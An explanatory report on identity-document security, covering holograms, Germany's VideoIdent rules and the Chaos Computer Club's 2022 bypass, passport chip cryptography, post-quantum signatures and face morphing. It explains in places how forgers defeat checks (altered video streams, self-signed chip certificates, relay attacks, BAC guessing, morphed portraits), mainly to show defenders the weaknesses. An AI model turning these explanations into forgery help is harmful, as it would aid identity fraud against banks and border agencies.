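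A hologram works through microscopic grooves, about a thousandth of a millimetre apart, pressed into the surface of a thin reflective film. The colour-shifting ink on banknotes relies instead on the thickness of a transparent layer. Light waves from neighbouring grooves in a hologram travel slightly different distances to the eye, and they reinforce each other only if the difference is a whole number of wavelengths. For evenly spaced parallel grooves, this happens when d (sin α + sin β) = m λ, where d is the spacing, α the angle at which the light arrives, β the angle at which it leaves towards the viewer, λ the wavelength and m a whole number. Both angles are measured from the perpendicular, on the same side.

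If the grooves are 1,000 nanometres apart, a lamp stands 30 degrees to one side, and the viewer looks straight at the card, the reinforced wavelength for m = 1 is 500 nanometres, which is blue-green. Tilting the card by five degrees changes the angles to 35 and 5 degrees and raises the wavelength to 661 nanometres, which is red. Tilting it five degrees the other way gives 335 nanometres, which is ultraviolet, so the patch looks dark.

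Designers store several pictures in one place by dividing the film into tiny areas with different groove spacings and directions, so that different areas light up at different angles. As the angle changes, the viewer might see a number turn into a coat of arms, or a line that seems to travel across the card.

A flat copy of a hologram can't change with the viewing angle because ink absorbs some colours and scatters the rest in all directions. It shows the same picture from every side, the one the camera recorded. A sharper printer doesn't help much, since even at 1,200 dots per inch the dots are 21 micrometres apart, about 20 times the spacing of the hologram's grooves. But ordinary shiny foil also changes colour, so an inspector has to know which pictures should appear.

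### Engraving inside the card

Card makers often make identity cards by fusing sheets of polycarbonate, a tough plastic, into a single block with heat and pressure. A laser then shines through the clear upper sheets and blackens a layer underneath to form the portrait and personal details. Because these marks are inside the plastic, there is no ink on the surface to scrape off. A forger can add dark marks but can't remove the existing ones without damaging the card.

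The changeable laser image on cards such as Maryland's uses the same process. The manufacturer forms a row of tiny lenses in the card's surface and engraves through them with a laser from two directions. Each lens directs the laser to a different strip of the layer below for each direction. A viewer looking from the first direction sees only the strips engraved from that direction, and tilting the card shows the others.

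Issuers also make the portrait hard to replace by overlapping it with other features. In older documents, the photograph was often a separate print under a laminate, and a forger who opened the laminate could swap it. On a modern card, fine background lines run through the portrait, a hologram may cover part of it, and a smaller second portrait often appears elsewhere. A forger who replaces the face has to continue every line across the new one, restore the hologram and change the second portrait to match. Vinogradov found that image generators also handle this overlap poorly.

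### BaFin's rules for the video call

BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, issued its first guidance on VideoIdent in 2014 and tried to tighten it in 2016. According to the law firm CMS's *Germany*, the 2016 version would have limited the procedure to credit institutions and required every customer to send a bank transfer from an existing account. BaFin suspended that version and replaced it with *Circular 3/2017 (GW)*, which took effect on 15 June 2017 and contains neither rule. The transfer would have provided evidence from outside the video, so without it the decision depended more on what the agent could see. *New regulations for video identification*, an article in BaFin's 2017 annual report, explains that the rules should prevent crime and also accommodate customers' wish for a seamless process.

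VideoIdent's legal basis is the Federal Ministry of Finance's interpretation that the customer and the agent are "face to face" during a video call and can perceive each other, even though they are in different places. VideoIdent therefore falls under the ordinary rules for customers who are present, and banks do not have to apply the stricter checks for absent ones.

The call must be live and uninterrupted, over an end-to-end encrypted connection. The agent must be a trained employee of the firm or its contractor, working in a room with restricted access, and the firm must assign calls unpredictably. The document must have a machine-readable zone and features visible in ordinary white light.

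The agent then checks at least three security features, chosen at random from different categories:

| Category | Features BaFin lists |
|---|---|
| Diffractive | Holograms, Identigram, kinematic (moving) structures |
| Personalisation | Tilted laser images, typography |
| Material | Window, security thread, optically variable ink |
| Security printing | Microlettering, guilloche (fine interlaced lines) |

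The Identigram is a holographic feature of German identity cards that includes a second picture of the holder. A card with all ten features would allow 60 combinations of three, so a forger can't know which features to prepare. But 12 of those combinations include no diffractive feature, so an agent can follow the rule without choosing the hologram.

In other steps, the customer tilts the card horizontally or vertically on request, uses a finger to cover a part of it that the system picks at random, and moves a hand across their face. The agent enlarges stills from these movements and looks for errors in the picture where the finger meets the card. Software or the agent compares the card's main portrait with its second one, and software recalculates the check digits in the machine-readable zone. At the end, the customer enters a one-time code sent by text message or email. If the light or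 the connection is too poor for any of this, the agent must end the call.

BaFin also expects image quality good enough to show microlettering, so the customer may have to hold part of the card close to the camera.

Agents also have to establish that the customer wants the product and is not acting under pressure or deception. *Falscher Job, echtes Konto*, published in December 2026 by the VideoIdent provider WebID, analyses more than 2,100 cases in which fraudsters used fake job offers to get people to open accounts by video call, then laundered money through them. The card in these cases is genuine and belongs to the person holding it, so examining the hologram can't expose the fraud, and only the conversation might.

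### The Chaos Computer Club's demonstration

On 10 August 2022 the Chaos Computer Club, a German association of hackers and security researchers, announced that it had defeated VideoIdent. *Chaos Computer Club hacks Video-Ident* (erdgeist, 2022) reports that Martin Tschirsich, a security researcher with the club, had deceived six VideoIdent services. Some of these services used human agents and others used software, and none of the providers had noticed.

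Tschirsich used one of the false identifications to open the electronic health record of a consenting test person. The record contained filled prescriptions, sick notes, diagnoses and original treatment documents. The club says that the same method could in principle have opened the record of any of the 73 million people with public health insurance in Germany, and that an interested hobbyist could have carried out the attack quickly and with little effort.

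The club's announcement does not give the number of failed attempts, so it provides no estimate of how often such an attack succeeds. It is strong evidence that the attack could work against several services and expose real medical data. Six services failed, so a mistake by one company is an unlikely explanation, and the test ended with access to a real health record. The club was not neutral, since it wanted VideoIdent discontinued in all sensitive applications, but its access to the record is hard to explain away.

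Days after receiving the findings, Gematik, the agency responsible for the German health system's digital network, banned VideoIdent from that network until further notice. Some authorities had warned of the problem for years. According to erdgeist, the federal data protection commissioner had in 2020 declared VideoIdent inadmissible for access to health data that needs very high protection, and the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) had also raised concerns. The government had answered that it knew of no concrete security incidents.

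Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital companies, objected that gematik had blocked every provider without warning instead of approaching those under suspicion and working on solutions. It asked gematik to readmit providers without security flaws, and argued that isolated incidents are as unavoidable online as offline. The club wanted to reverse the burden of proof, so that providers would have to demonstrate their security in regular independent tests under real attack conditions. Bitkom's proposal would need similar tests, because gematik could not otherwise tell which providers had no flaws.

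Nect (2022), a Hamburg provider whose software does the checking without an agent, offered insurers alternative procedures that December. It also said it had received confirmation that insurers could again use its existing method to register customers for their online branches.

### A picture of a hologram

When a border guard tilts a passport, light reaches the guard's eyes directly from the hologram film. The film's grooves change the hologram's appearance with the angle, so a printed copy fails this test. Over video, the agent sees images on a screen that the customer's camera and software have produced. A customer who controls the camera, the software or the connection can send images that don't come from a card.

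A hologram protects a video check only as far as the verifier can trust the video. Its grooves are still hard to copy, but an attacker who can alter the stream only has to reproduce how they look, at video resolution, for a few minutes. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because it stops outsiders from changing the call in transit, and this attacker is one of the two people on the call.

Random requests still help, because an attacker who prepares a recording can't know which corner they will be told to cover, so they must produce false images live. How difficult this is depends on current technology, and it has been getting easier. Singapore alone recorded more than 1,200 deepfake scams over live video in January 2026, up from 43 a year earlier, according to Biometric Update's *Fraunhofer develops real-time deepfake detector for video calls*. Those scams imitated people, not identity cards,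 but they show that criminals already alter many live calls.

Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, recommended in September 2025 that firms ask for video of the customer tilting the document. Such a video is better evidence than a single photograph, but it doesn't show where the images came from.

Providers try to counter this by controlling the device. In an interview for heise online's *eHealth* (2025), Nect's founder, Benny Bennet Jürgens, said the company accepts identifications only through its own phone app, not through a web browser, where it is easier to feed in false camera images. He claimed that a hardened app practically prevents replay attacks. He also said Nect sees attempts to get around its checks every day, though most are careless. Providers can't count the attempts that matter most, which are those nobody notices, as in 2022.

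### Software that judges holograms

A program can also check the hologram as the card is tilted. It aligns the video frames so that the card appears to stay still, tracks each point on the card, and tests whether the colours change where the hologram should be. A stricter program also tests whether the correct images appear in the correct order.

Researchers had no public collection of videos for this until Koliaskina and colleagues released MIDV-Holo in 2023. Vinogradov describes it as 300 videos of 20 invented identity documents with holographic overlays. For each design, the collection also includes forgeries:

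- copies with no hologram
- copies with a hologram pattern drawn in an image editor
- printed photographs of an "original" that has a hologram
- documents with a replaced portrait

A program that only checks for changing colours should catch the three kinds of copy, since flat ink doesn't change colour. The replaced portrait is probably harder to catch. The rest of the document may still have a working hologram, so the software has to detect that the effect is missing or disturbed in one place.

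The program can also reject genuine cards. In the example with grooves 1,000 nanometres apart, the colours run from violet to red within about nine degrees of tilt. A customer who turns the card at 90 degrees a second in front of a camera taking 30 frames a second moves it three degrees between frames, so the colours appear in about three frames. Glare or a moment of poor focus can spoil all three. Asking the customer to tilt the card more slowly helps.

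Fifteen videos per design is a small sample. A program that made no mistakes on the 300 videos could still have a true error rate of about 1%, even on documents of this kind. Results on invented documents may also not carry over to real cards, although Vinogradov considers MIDV-Holo a step towards closing that gap.

All four kinds of forgery are also presentation attacks, because each is a physical object that somebody filmed. A low APCER (the share of attacks accepted as genuine) on MIDV-Holo would show that software recognises flat copies, but not how it handles an altered video stream. A program that judges only the colours in the picture could accept a well-drawn false hologram as readily as a human agent does.

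### The chip in the health system

Gematik still bans agent-led video calls, but it has since approved a form of video identification that does not rely on the picture alone. In Nect's "ePass" procedure, the customer's phone reads the data on the identity card's chip by near-field radio, and software compares it with the customer's face on video. Gematik approved the procedure in August 2025 for ordering the PIN of a health card, and at the end of November for creating a HealthID, the login for health records and electronic prescriptions.

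A law that took effect on 1 January 2026 gave the procedure its legal basis. heise online's *Majority of health insurers offer extended video identification* (2026) reports that the IT company Bitmarck planned to offer the procedure to its roughly 80 insurers from 25 March. The BSI considers the combination more robust than video alone. The BSI had not formally reviewed Nect's procedure when Jürgens gave the interview because, he said, the test catalogues were not finished. He added that German rules require people to review 4% of all cases, including successful ones.

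### VideoIdent in German law in 2026

Banks can still use VideoIdent in 2026 under the rules from 2017. BaFin had committed to reviewing those rules within three years to check that they were still adequate given technological advances. In April 2024 the Finance Ministry published a draft ordinance to give VideoIdent a firmer legal basis, but the German parliament's lobby register still listed it as a ministry draft in the summer of 2026.

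The rules differ outside finance. Landeshauptstadt Mainz (2025), the city's administration, describes BaFin's circular as governing VideoIdent in the financial sector. Bayerisches Innenministerium's *Anlage 1* (2025), guidance on the Money Laundering Act for firms based in Bavaria, does not permit identification under the circular "until further notice". The guidance appears to cover only firms that BaFin does not supervise. If so, an estate agent in Munich can't use VideoIdent to identify a client, although a bank there can.

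Defenders of VideoIdent mostly want the 2017 rules to stay unchanged. Bundesverband deutscher Banken's *Vorschläge zur Einführung einer Rechtsverordnung zur Videoidentifizierung (GwVideoIdentV-E)* (2024), the private banks' entry in the Lobbyregister, supports keeping what it calls a proven procedure. In another entry, a second group warns against tightening security until VideoIdent becomes practically unusable, and opposes requiring firms that offer it to offer an electronic identity check as well. A third group objected in its entry that the draft regulation would exclude identity documents from other EU countries.

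The draft would have required extra checks when an agent relied only on holograms or other colour-changing or moving structures in the first category of features. A statement filed in the Lobbyregister objected that this contradicted the rule that checks must not follow a fixed pattern. The objection has some force, since a predictable check is easier to prepare for, but it doesn't address the proposal's apparent concern that such effects are weak evidence on a screen. The payment institutions' association, BVZI, by contrast, welcomed the plan for a statutory basis.

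The defenders' best argument is that ending VideoIdent at once would send many customers to a branch or a post office. Germans can prove their identity online with the chip in their identity card and a PIN, but few do. Bitkom pointed out in 2022 that many people had not activated the function, did not have their PIN or didn't know how it worked. IDnow, which sells identity checks, put use of the function at about 1.5% among its German banking and finance customers, and noted that many banks did not offer it. VideoIdent has reached one in two Germans, according to a 2026 PwC study cited in Verimi's *Video identification*.

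But the chip is little used partly because VideoIdent succeeded. Banks whose customers can already open accounts by video have little reason to add a second method, and those customers have little reason to look for their PINs. Verimi, which sells competing methods, compares VideoIdent to the fax machine, which German offices kept for decades because it was there first.

European law will probably settle the matter before the German government does. A new EU anti-money-laundering regulation replaces the German act's rules on 10 July 2027, according to Regierungspräsidium Darmstadt's *Erstinformation für Verpflichtete unter der Aufsicht der Regierungspräsidien in Hessen (außer Glücksspielsektor)* (2026). Banks must accept the EU's digital identity wallet by the end of that year. At an event in Vienna in November 2026, the signature company Sproof and the consultancy PwC said the wallet would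 finally replace error-prone procedures such as VideoIdent. IT Finanzmagazin's *Sproof erklärt Video-Ident für erledigt und öffnet eine EUDI-Sandbox* (2026) noted that Sproof, which was promoting its own test environment for the wallet, did not disclose the environment's price or underlying technology.

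## Chip passports and digital signatures

Most countries now issue electronic passports, which contain a chip and an antenna. A reader held close to the passport can fetch the holder's details and portrait, along with the issuing country's digital signature on that data.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the rules for chip passports in Doc 9303, a thirteen-part standard. According to ICAO's *Doc 9303, Machine Readable Travel Documents, Part 1*, the agency began work on machine-readable passports in 1968, published the first edition of the standard in 1980 and added specifications for chips in 2006. By 2020, more than two-thirds of states issued passports with chips, according to Biometric Update's *ICAO publishes Master List of digital certificates for biometric passport authentication*.

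### What the chip stores

The chip keeps its contents in separate files, which ICAO calls data groups. The most important are:

| File | Contents | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Data group 1 | The text of the machine-readable zone, including name, document number, date of birth and expiry date | Required |
| Data group 2 | The holder's face | Required |
| Data groups 3 and 4 | Fingerprints and irises | Optional |
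| Data group 14 | Security settings, including the public key for chip authentication | Depends on the chip |
| Data group 15 | The public key for active authentication | Depends on the chip |
| Document Security Object | A list of the other files' hashes, the signature on that list, and the signer's certificate | Required |

The issuing country computes a hash of each file, puts the hashes in a list and signs the list. This lets a reader check one file without reading the others. For example, a border system without permission to read the fingerprints can still check the name and the face.

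### Changing one letter of a name

Suppose a passport belongs to someone called LARA, and a toy hash adds up the positions of the letters in the alphabet and keeps the last digit. The positions are 12, 1, 18 and 1, which add up to 32, so the hash of the name file is 2. If the hash of the face file is 7, the list of hashes is 27.

The country signs the list with the toy RSA keys used earlier, a private key of 7 and a public key of 33 and 3. It raises 27 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 3, as the signature. A border officer's reader raises 3 to the third power and gets 27, which matches the list. The reader then hashes the name and the face itself, gets 2 and 7, and accepts the data.

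A forger who changes LARA to KARA lowers the sum to 31 and the hash to 1. The list still has 2, so the check fails. If the forger also changes the list to 17, the old signature still gives 27, so the signature check fails. The correct signature for 17 is 8, and the forger needs the country's private key to compute it. Replacing the portrait also fails, because it changes the hash of the face file.

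The toy hash has only ten possible values, so about one altered name in ten would pass by chance. Real passports use hashes of at least 224 binary digits, which makes a chance match practically impossible. The signing software also hashes the list itself before signing it, a step the toy example leaves out.

ICAO calls this check passive authentication because the chip sends its files and the reader does all the computing. It is the only cryptographic check that every chip passport must support.

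### The country certificate

Passive authentication works only if the verifier has the right public key. Each country sets up a single Country Signing Certification Authority, which uses its private key to sign certificates for "document signers", the systems that sign individual passports. Each certificate states that a certain public key belongs to a certain document signer. The passport's chip carries the document signer's certificate, but the verifier has to get the authority's own certificate from somewhere other than the passport.

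A full check therefore has three steps. The reader uses the country's public key to check the document signer's certificate. It then uses the public key in that certificate to check the list of hashes. Finally, it hashes the files it has read and compares the results with the list.

The first step, comparing the chip's certificate with the issuing country's genuine certificate, is easy to leave out, but without it the check cannot show that a passport is genuine. A forger can write any name and portrait to a blank chip, generate a new pair of keys, sign the list of hashes and add a certificate that names a real country as the issuer. The signature and the hashes will all match, because the forger computed them correctly. Software that skips the first step may therefore report a valid signature on a forged passport.

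ICAO's *Doc 9303, Machine Readable Travel Documents, Part 11* (2015) also recommends checking that the country code is the same in the certificates, on the chip and in the printed machine-readable zone, so that a genuine signer in one country can't vouch for a passport from another. The passport's date of issue should fall within the period when the signer was allowed to use its key.

ICAO recommends that a document signer use a private key for at most three months and then erase it. The country's private key should stay in use for three to five years. The matching public keys must remain valid much longer, because a border officer may need to check a passport on the last day of its validity. For ten-year passports, a document signer's certificate lasts about 10 years and the country's certificate 13 to 15.

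### Copied chips

Passive authentication doesn't detect an exact copy of a chip, because the copy has the same files and signature. *Crossing Borders*, a 2008 study of the European passport, treated cloning as a separate problem that needed its own protection. The verification company Signicat writes that making any number of such copies is trivial with the right tools.

A copied chip contains the original holder's name and face, so an impostor needs to resemble that person or get past the face comparison. At a staffed border, the officer can also compare the chip with the printed page and inspect the booklet. For this reason, ICAO recommends a physical inspection alongside passive authentication. A remote verifier can't inspect the booklet, so copies are a greater risk online.

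Doc 9303 offers two main ways to detect copies. Both depend on a private key that the chip uses but never releases.

In active authentication, the reader sends the chip a random 8-byte number. The chip signs it with its private key, and the reader checks the signature with the public key in data group 15. The issuing country's list of hashes covers that public key, so a forger can't substitute another one. A copied chip has the public key but not the private one, so it can't sign the number. Replaying an old signature doesn't work either, because the reader chooses a new number each time from about 18 billion billion possibilities.

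Active authentication has a privacy drawback. The reader is supposed to send the chip a random number to sign, but it could instead send one that encodes the time and place. The signature would then be lasting evidence, which anyone could check, that the passport had been there at that time.

Chip authentication avoids this by replacing the signature with a Diffie-Hellman key agreement, a method by which two devices arrive at the same secret number without ever sending it. Suppose both start from the numbers 5 and 23:

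1. The chip's private key is 6. Raising 5 to the sixth power and keeping the remainder after division by 23 gives its public key, 8.
2. The reader picks a temporary private number, 15, and computes its public number, 19, in the same way.
3. They exchange the public numbers. The chip raises 19 to the sixth power and the reader raises 8 to the fifteenth. Both get the remainder 2.

The chip and the reader then derive new encryption keys from the shared secret and use them for the rest of the session. A copied chip doesn't have the private key, so it can't compute the secret, and the reader rejects its messages. A record of the exchange can't prove to anyone else that the chip took part, because the reader could have produced the record by itself.

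Neither method is compulsory, and issuers sometimes implement them badly. ICAO's *Technical Advisory Group on the Traveller Identification Programme (TAG/TRIP) Fifth Meeting Report* (2025) describes some states whose passports support chip authentication but lack a piece of data that chip readers need to start it. Border systems therefore can't confirm that these chips are genuine. The proposed remedy is for the reader to try a method the country is known to use.

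If a passport has an anti-copying key, a copier can't hide the key by leaving out the file that contains it, because the signed list of hashes still includes that file's hash. This works only if the reader compares the files it finds with the list and then tests the key.

### Who can read the chip

If a passport chip responded to every reader, a stranger could read it through a bag, which is called skimming, or eavesdrop from several metres away as it communicates with a border officer's reader. A metal mesh in the cover can prevent skimming but not eavesdropping. ICAO therefore recommends that the chip release its data only to a reader that has information from the printed page, which suggests that the holder has handed the passport over.

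The older method is Basic Access Control (BAC). The reader scans the document number, date of birth and expiry date from the machine-readable zone, hashes them, and derives two secret keys from the hash. The chip, which has the same keys, sends a random number, and the reader returns it encrypted with a random number of its own. The chip decrypts the message, confirms that its number is there and answers in the same way. Both sides then combine further random values into new keys that encrypt everything they send afterwards.

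BAC's weakness is that its starting information is easy to guess. With a nine-digit document number, 100 years of possible birthdays and ten years of possible expiry dates, there are about 130 million billion combinations. A computer that tested a billion a second against a recorded exchange between chip and reader would need about four years to try them all. But an eavesdropper who knew the holder's birthday and could narrow the document number to a million possibilities would have only 3.65 billion combinations left, which the same computer could test in under four seconds.

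Password Authenticated Connection Establishment (PACE) prevents an eavesdropper from testing password guesses against a recorded exchange between the chip and the reader. The two devices use the printed information only to authenticate each other, and they derive the session's encryption keys from a Diffie-Hellman agreement with new random numbers. An attacker has to try each guess on the chip itself, so a short password is enough. ICAO considers six digits sufficient, and many documents have such a number printed on the front. At one guess a second, trying all million possibilities would take more than 11 days near the passport.

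Countries are now replacing BAC with PACE. According to Identity Week, an industry publication, ICAO requires them to support PACE in new passports from 1 January 2027, to stop issuing passports with BAC a year later, and to have the last of these out of circulation by 2038. Border systems need to support both methods until then.

*Discovering ePassport Vulnerabilities using Bisimilarity* (2020) finds that a chip still responds differently to successful and failed PACE attempts. An observer could use the difference to recognise the same passport again, but not to learn what is on it.

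BAC and PACE also don't identify who is reading the chip. *Crossing Borders* (2008) points out that anyone who knows the machine-readable zone can complete BAC. Someone who has a photo of the passport page with that zone and gets close to the passport can therefore read the portrait and personal details from the chip. The photo already shows most of this information, but the chip's copy comes with the issuer's signature. Fingerprints can have stronger protection, since ICAO lets issuers restrict them to readers with special authorisation.

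### When one key fails

A forger who obtains a country's private key can sign as many false identities as they like, whereas one who learns to imitate a hologram still has to make every copy. Every properly working reader will accept the signed identities until the country reports the theft.

ICAO acknowledges that the theft of a country's key would cast doubt on every passport that depends on it. It describes revoking the country's certificate as "both extreme and difficult". The country would have to create a new key, distribute a new certificate and confirm it with every receiving state by independent means.

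Losing a document signer's key does less damage than losing the country's root key, and the three-month limit on using each signer's key reduces the damage further. If a country issues 6 million passports a year and uses one signer's key at a time, each key covers about 1.5 million passports. Using several keys at once, or replacing them more often, reduces the number of passports affected by a lost key. A country must distribute notice of a revoked certificate within 48 hours, although remote border posts may take longer to receive it.

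Revoking a signer's certificate invalidates the electronic check on every passport signed under it, nearly all of which are genuine. Because the revocation list covers certificates, not individual passports, reporting a single stolen passport requires a separate database.

A mistake in generating private keys can be as damaging as their theft. If a chip's software chooses the keys from too few possibilities, an attacker may be able to compute them from the public keys. Every document made with that software has the same weakness, and replacing the software protects new documents but not those already issued.

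A passport remains valid when its chip check fails, because border officers can still examine the booklet, its holograms and its printing. A remote verifier cannot. If it accepts a photograph of the document when the chip check fails, a forger can bypass the protection of the signature.

Less serious faults can also make genuine chips fail. ICAO is replacing the format for the face image, which its 2025 meeting report calls the most significant change for states since chip passports began. In a test in Sydney in October 2024, 25% of sample passports had the new format encoded correctly, and border systems displayed the image from 79% of correctly encoded reference cards. Four months later in Singapore, the figures were 82% and 95%. Even at the Singapore rates, a verifier that treated every failed reading as fraud would accuse many honest travellers.

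### Reading a chip with a phone

Many phones can read passport chips with the same short-range radio they use for contactless payments. The applicant scans the machine-readable zone with the camera, which gives the app the information it needs to open the chip, and then holds the phone against the passport. The app sends the signed files to the verifier.

The UK used this method in its EU Settlement Scheme, which let EU citizens living in the country secure their right to stay after Brexit. Applicants could use a Home Office app to read the chip in their passport or identity card and photograph their face for comparison with the portrait on the chip. People who could not use the app could send their documents by post.

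In such a check, passive authentication shows that a country issued these details and this portrait, and that nobody has changed them. The verifier no longer has to trust the applicant's phone for this, because tampering with the files would break the signature. That removes the main problem with German VideoIdent, where the agent has to trust a video stream that the customer controls. Pictures from a template service such as OnlyFake would also fail the check, because they contain no signed data.

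The signature check has to run where the applicant can't interfere with it. If the app checks the signature and sends only the answer "valid", an attacker can alter the app to send the same answer for any data. Signicat, which sells phone-based chip reading, says checking on a server is more secure in most cases. The server should also choose the random numbers for active or chip authentication, since an app under the attacker's control could reuse old ones.

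Passive authentication alone doesn't show that the applicant has the passport. Someone who once read the chip, such as a dishonest hotel clerk, could send the same files again later. Active or chip authentication with a new random number prevents this, but Inverid, another seller of chip-reading software, notes that issuing countries don't have to implement either one. A bank must therefore either reject genuine passports that support neither check or accept them without being able to tell whether the chip data was copied.

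A successful anti-copying check shows only that the genuine chip took part in the session. In a relay attack, the attacker passes messages between the verifier and a genuine passport elsewhere. The chip computes every answer correctly, so the check succeeds. Phone checks are particularly vulnerable because the server already communicates with the chip through the applicant's phone and the internet. The server can't measure how far the passport is from the phone, and an extra delay of a few hundredths of a second could also come from a slow chip or a poor connection.

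A relay attack requires a genuine passport within range of a reader and the information needed to unlock its chip, so it is harder to repeat than an attack that sends stored files. It also doesn't change the portrait on the chip, so the attacker still has to match that face unless the holder is an accomplice, who could have completed the check in person.

Linking a passport to its holder depends on the face comparison, which a forger with a deepfake may find easier to defeat than the chip's digital signature. The chip improves the comparison by supplying the issuer's portrait without a hologram or background lines across it. The signature gives no protection if the issuer accepted a false portrait and put it in a genuine passport.

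### Documents and countries that the check leaves out

About a third of states did not issue chip passports in 2020, and most driver's licences have no chip with signed data. A service that accepts only chips excludes people whose documents lack signed chips and people whose phones can't read them. If it lets these people upload a photograph instead, a forger can claim to be one of them. Checks at a branch or by post are slower, but they let the verifier inspect the physical document. Signed licences held on phones may eventually provide another option.

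The verifier also needs certificates from every country whose passports it accepts. Governments mainly exchange these directly, and ICAO lists diplomatic courier, email and downloads among the methods. The receiving country should confirm the first certificate from each country through an independent channel, such as a telephone call, because a forger who got a false certificate into the system could sign passports for an invented authority.

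ICAO makes this easier with its Public Key Directory, a shared database of document signers' certificates and revocation lists. Countries must join to upload, but anyone may read it. ICAO launched a new version in March 2026, according to ATC News' *New ICAO border system will enhance security and process travellers faster* (2026). The directory stores country certificates only as part of "Master Lists", signed collections of certificates that a state or organisation has checked.

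ICAO (2026) publishes its own Master List, with 597 certificates from countries that take part in the directory. The number of countries is much smaller because a country that replaces its key every three to five years will have about three to five valid certificates at a time, and the list can also contain certificates that link an old key to a new one. Countries outside the directory may be missing.

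Private companies have had more difficulty getting certificates than border agencies. When ICAO published its first Master List, its secretary general said the certificates were also available for "non-state non-commercial use", Identity Week reported, which doesn't cover a bank opening an account for profit. Banks and their suppliers can use lists that governments publish. JMRTD, a software project for reading passport chips, has also collected links to country certificates found through web searches, but it advises readers not to trust its list and to download each certificate from the government that issued it.

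If the verifier doesn't have a country's certificate, it can't tell a genuine passport from one that a forger signed. Software should report this as "unable to check", separately from a pass or a fail. If a bank lets such cases through automatically, a forger only has to claim a nationality whose certificate the bank doesn't have. If it rejects all of them, it turns away honest customers because of a gap in its own records. Sending these cases to a different check avoids both problems, as long as that check requires more than a photograph.

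### Signatures that have to last ten years

Today's passport signatures use RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, which has shorter keys. A sufficiently large quantum computer could break RSA by factoring the large numbers in its keys, and could also break elliptic-curve signatures, but nobody has built one that large.

ICAO's 2026 presentation on the quantum threat rates the risk to passive authentication as the most severe, because it would affect a state's entire issuing system. Someone with a powerful enough quantum computer could take a document signer's public key from any passport and compute the private key, even if the country had erased its own copy years earlier. The anti-copying checks are also vulnerable. Chip authentication relies on elliptic curves, according to *Mapping Quantum Threats* (2025), an inventory of systems that depend on cryptography quantum computers could break.

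A country that changes only its new passports remains vulnerable until the old ones expire. If it switches to quantum-resistant signatures at the start of 2030 and its passports last ten years, verifiers must keep accepting the old signatures until the end of 2039. A forger who can break those signatures in 2036 can therefore make a false passport dated 2029. The country could revoke its old certificates, but this would also disable the chip check on every genuine passport issued before 2030. *A Survey of System Security in Contactless Electronic Passports* (2010) pointed out the underlying difficulty, that a country can't update the algorithm in a passport it has already issued.

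Quantum-resistant signatures already exist. Secure Identity Alliance's *Preparing for Post-Quantum Cryptography in Identity Documents* names ML-DSA as the new standard for signatures. Lepstra (2024), in *Post quantum solution for passive authentication*, a thesis that ICAO hosts, also discusses SLH-DSA, which rests on hash functions. Both produce much larger signatures than current methods. The table gives sizes in bytes for compact versions from NIST's standards. The last column adds up what a passport has to store, which is the signature on the list of hashes, the document signer's public key and the country's signature on the certificate:

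| Method | Public key | Signature | Total on the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptic curve (256-bit) | 64 | 64 | 192 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 | 6,152 |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 | 7,856 | 15,744 |

At 424 kilobits per second, the minimum speed that ICAO advises, the ML-DSA data would take about 0.12 seconds to read and the SLH-DSA data about 0.3 seconds, excluding overhead. Travellers would hardly notice the difference, but chips would need enough memory and border systems would need new software. Protecting the anti-copying checks is harder because the chip has to do the calculations for them itself. Passive authentication requires no calculation by the chip, so countries could upgrade it first.

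An ICAO working paper considers a hybrid scheme that combines a conventional signature with a quantum-resistant one. If the verifier requires both signatures, a forger has to break both methods. The hybrid also protects against unexpected weaknesses in the newer method, which mathematicians have studied for less time than RSA.

*AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that an internal version of Anthropic's Claude found new methods by which a quantum computer could attack ML-DSA and ML-KEM, a related encryption standard. The attack would still need many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe, and three accompanying papers supported the security of the family of methods behind both standards. The finding is therefore not a reason to abandon ML-DSA, although it strengthens the case for a hybrid.

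It also didn't weaken RSA, despite rumours that it had. The US National Security Agency nevertheless urged operators of national security systems to upgrade to quantum-resistant methods faster, according to Shao (2026), in *Days after Anthropic's cryptography breakthrough, NSA urges national security systems to speed*. Estonia's Police and Border Guard Board expects to be ready to move identity cards to quantum-resistant cryptography by 2030, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia aims to issue quantum-resistant ID cards by 2030* (2026). An official there said that cards already issued remain secure and valid until they expire. That is true now, but nobody can guarantee it for documents that expire many years from now.

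Work on passports is at an earlier stage. The EU-funded project PQC4eMRTD began in 2025 (Bielby, 2025, *EU-funded project launched to address quantum threats to machine-readable passports*). The card maker G+D is adding quantum-resistant protocols to identity chips through an EU research project (Jadhav, 2026, *G+D advances post-quantum identity cards through EU research project*). ICAO is still working on its specification and a timetable for the change. Even if countries could start issuing quantum-resistant passports in 2030, passport readers would have to accept the older signatures for another decade.

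## Face morphing in genuine passports

The digital signature on a passport chip protects the portrait from the moment the country signs it, but does not reveal whether the portrait was already false. In face morphing, someone blends photographs of two people into one picture that resembles both, and one of the two submits it with an ordinary passport application. If the picture is accepted, the passport office prints it in the booklet, stores it on the chip and signs it. Because the passport is genuine and unaltered, its holograms and engraving pass inspection, and it also passes passive authentication, the check of the issuer's signature. Either person can then travel on it.

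*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025), NIST's guidance for agencies that want to detect morphs, calls such a passport a "fraudulently obtained genuine" document. The problem also affects remote checks that read the chip. If a bank compares the applicant's live face with the chip's portrait, the second person can pass without a mask or deepfake, so a liveness check finds nothing wrong.

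### Why software accepts both people

Researchers have studied the attack since 2014, when *The Magic Passport* (Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni) described a wanted criminal who can't use his own passport and asks a friend for help. Its experiment mixed face images of two people into a realistic new one. According to *Face Morphing*, a page by the researchers' own laboratory at the University of Bologna, this was the first demonstration that automatic face recognition is very sensitive to such images.

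Face recognition software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and accepts the pair if the score is high enough. Suppose two photographs of the same person usually score about 90, photographs of strangers about 20, and a border gate accepts anything above 60. A blended portrait might score 75 with each of its two contributors, so the gate lets both through. Raising the threshold to 80 would stop them, but it would also stop honest travellers whose passport photograph is nine years old or badly lit, because such photographs score lower too.

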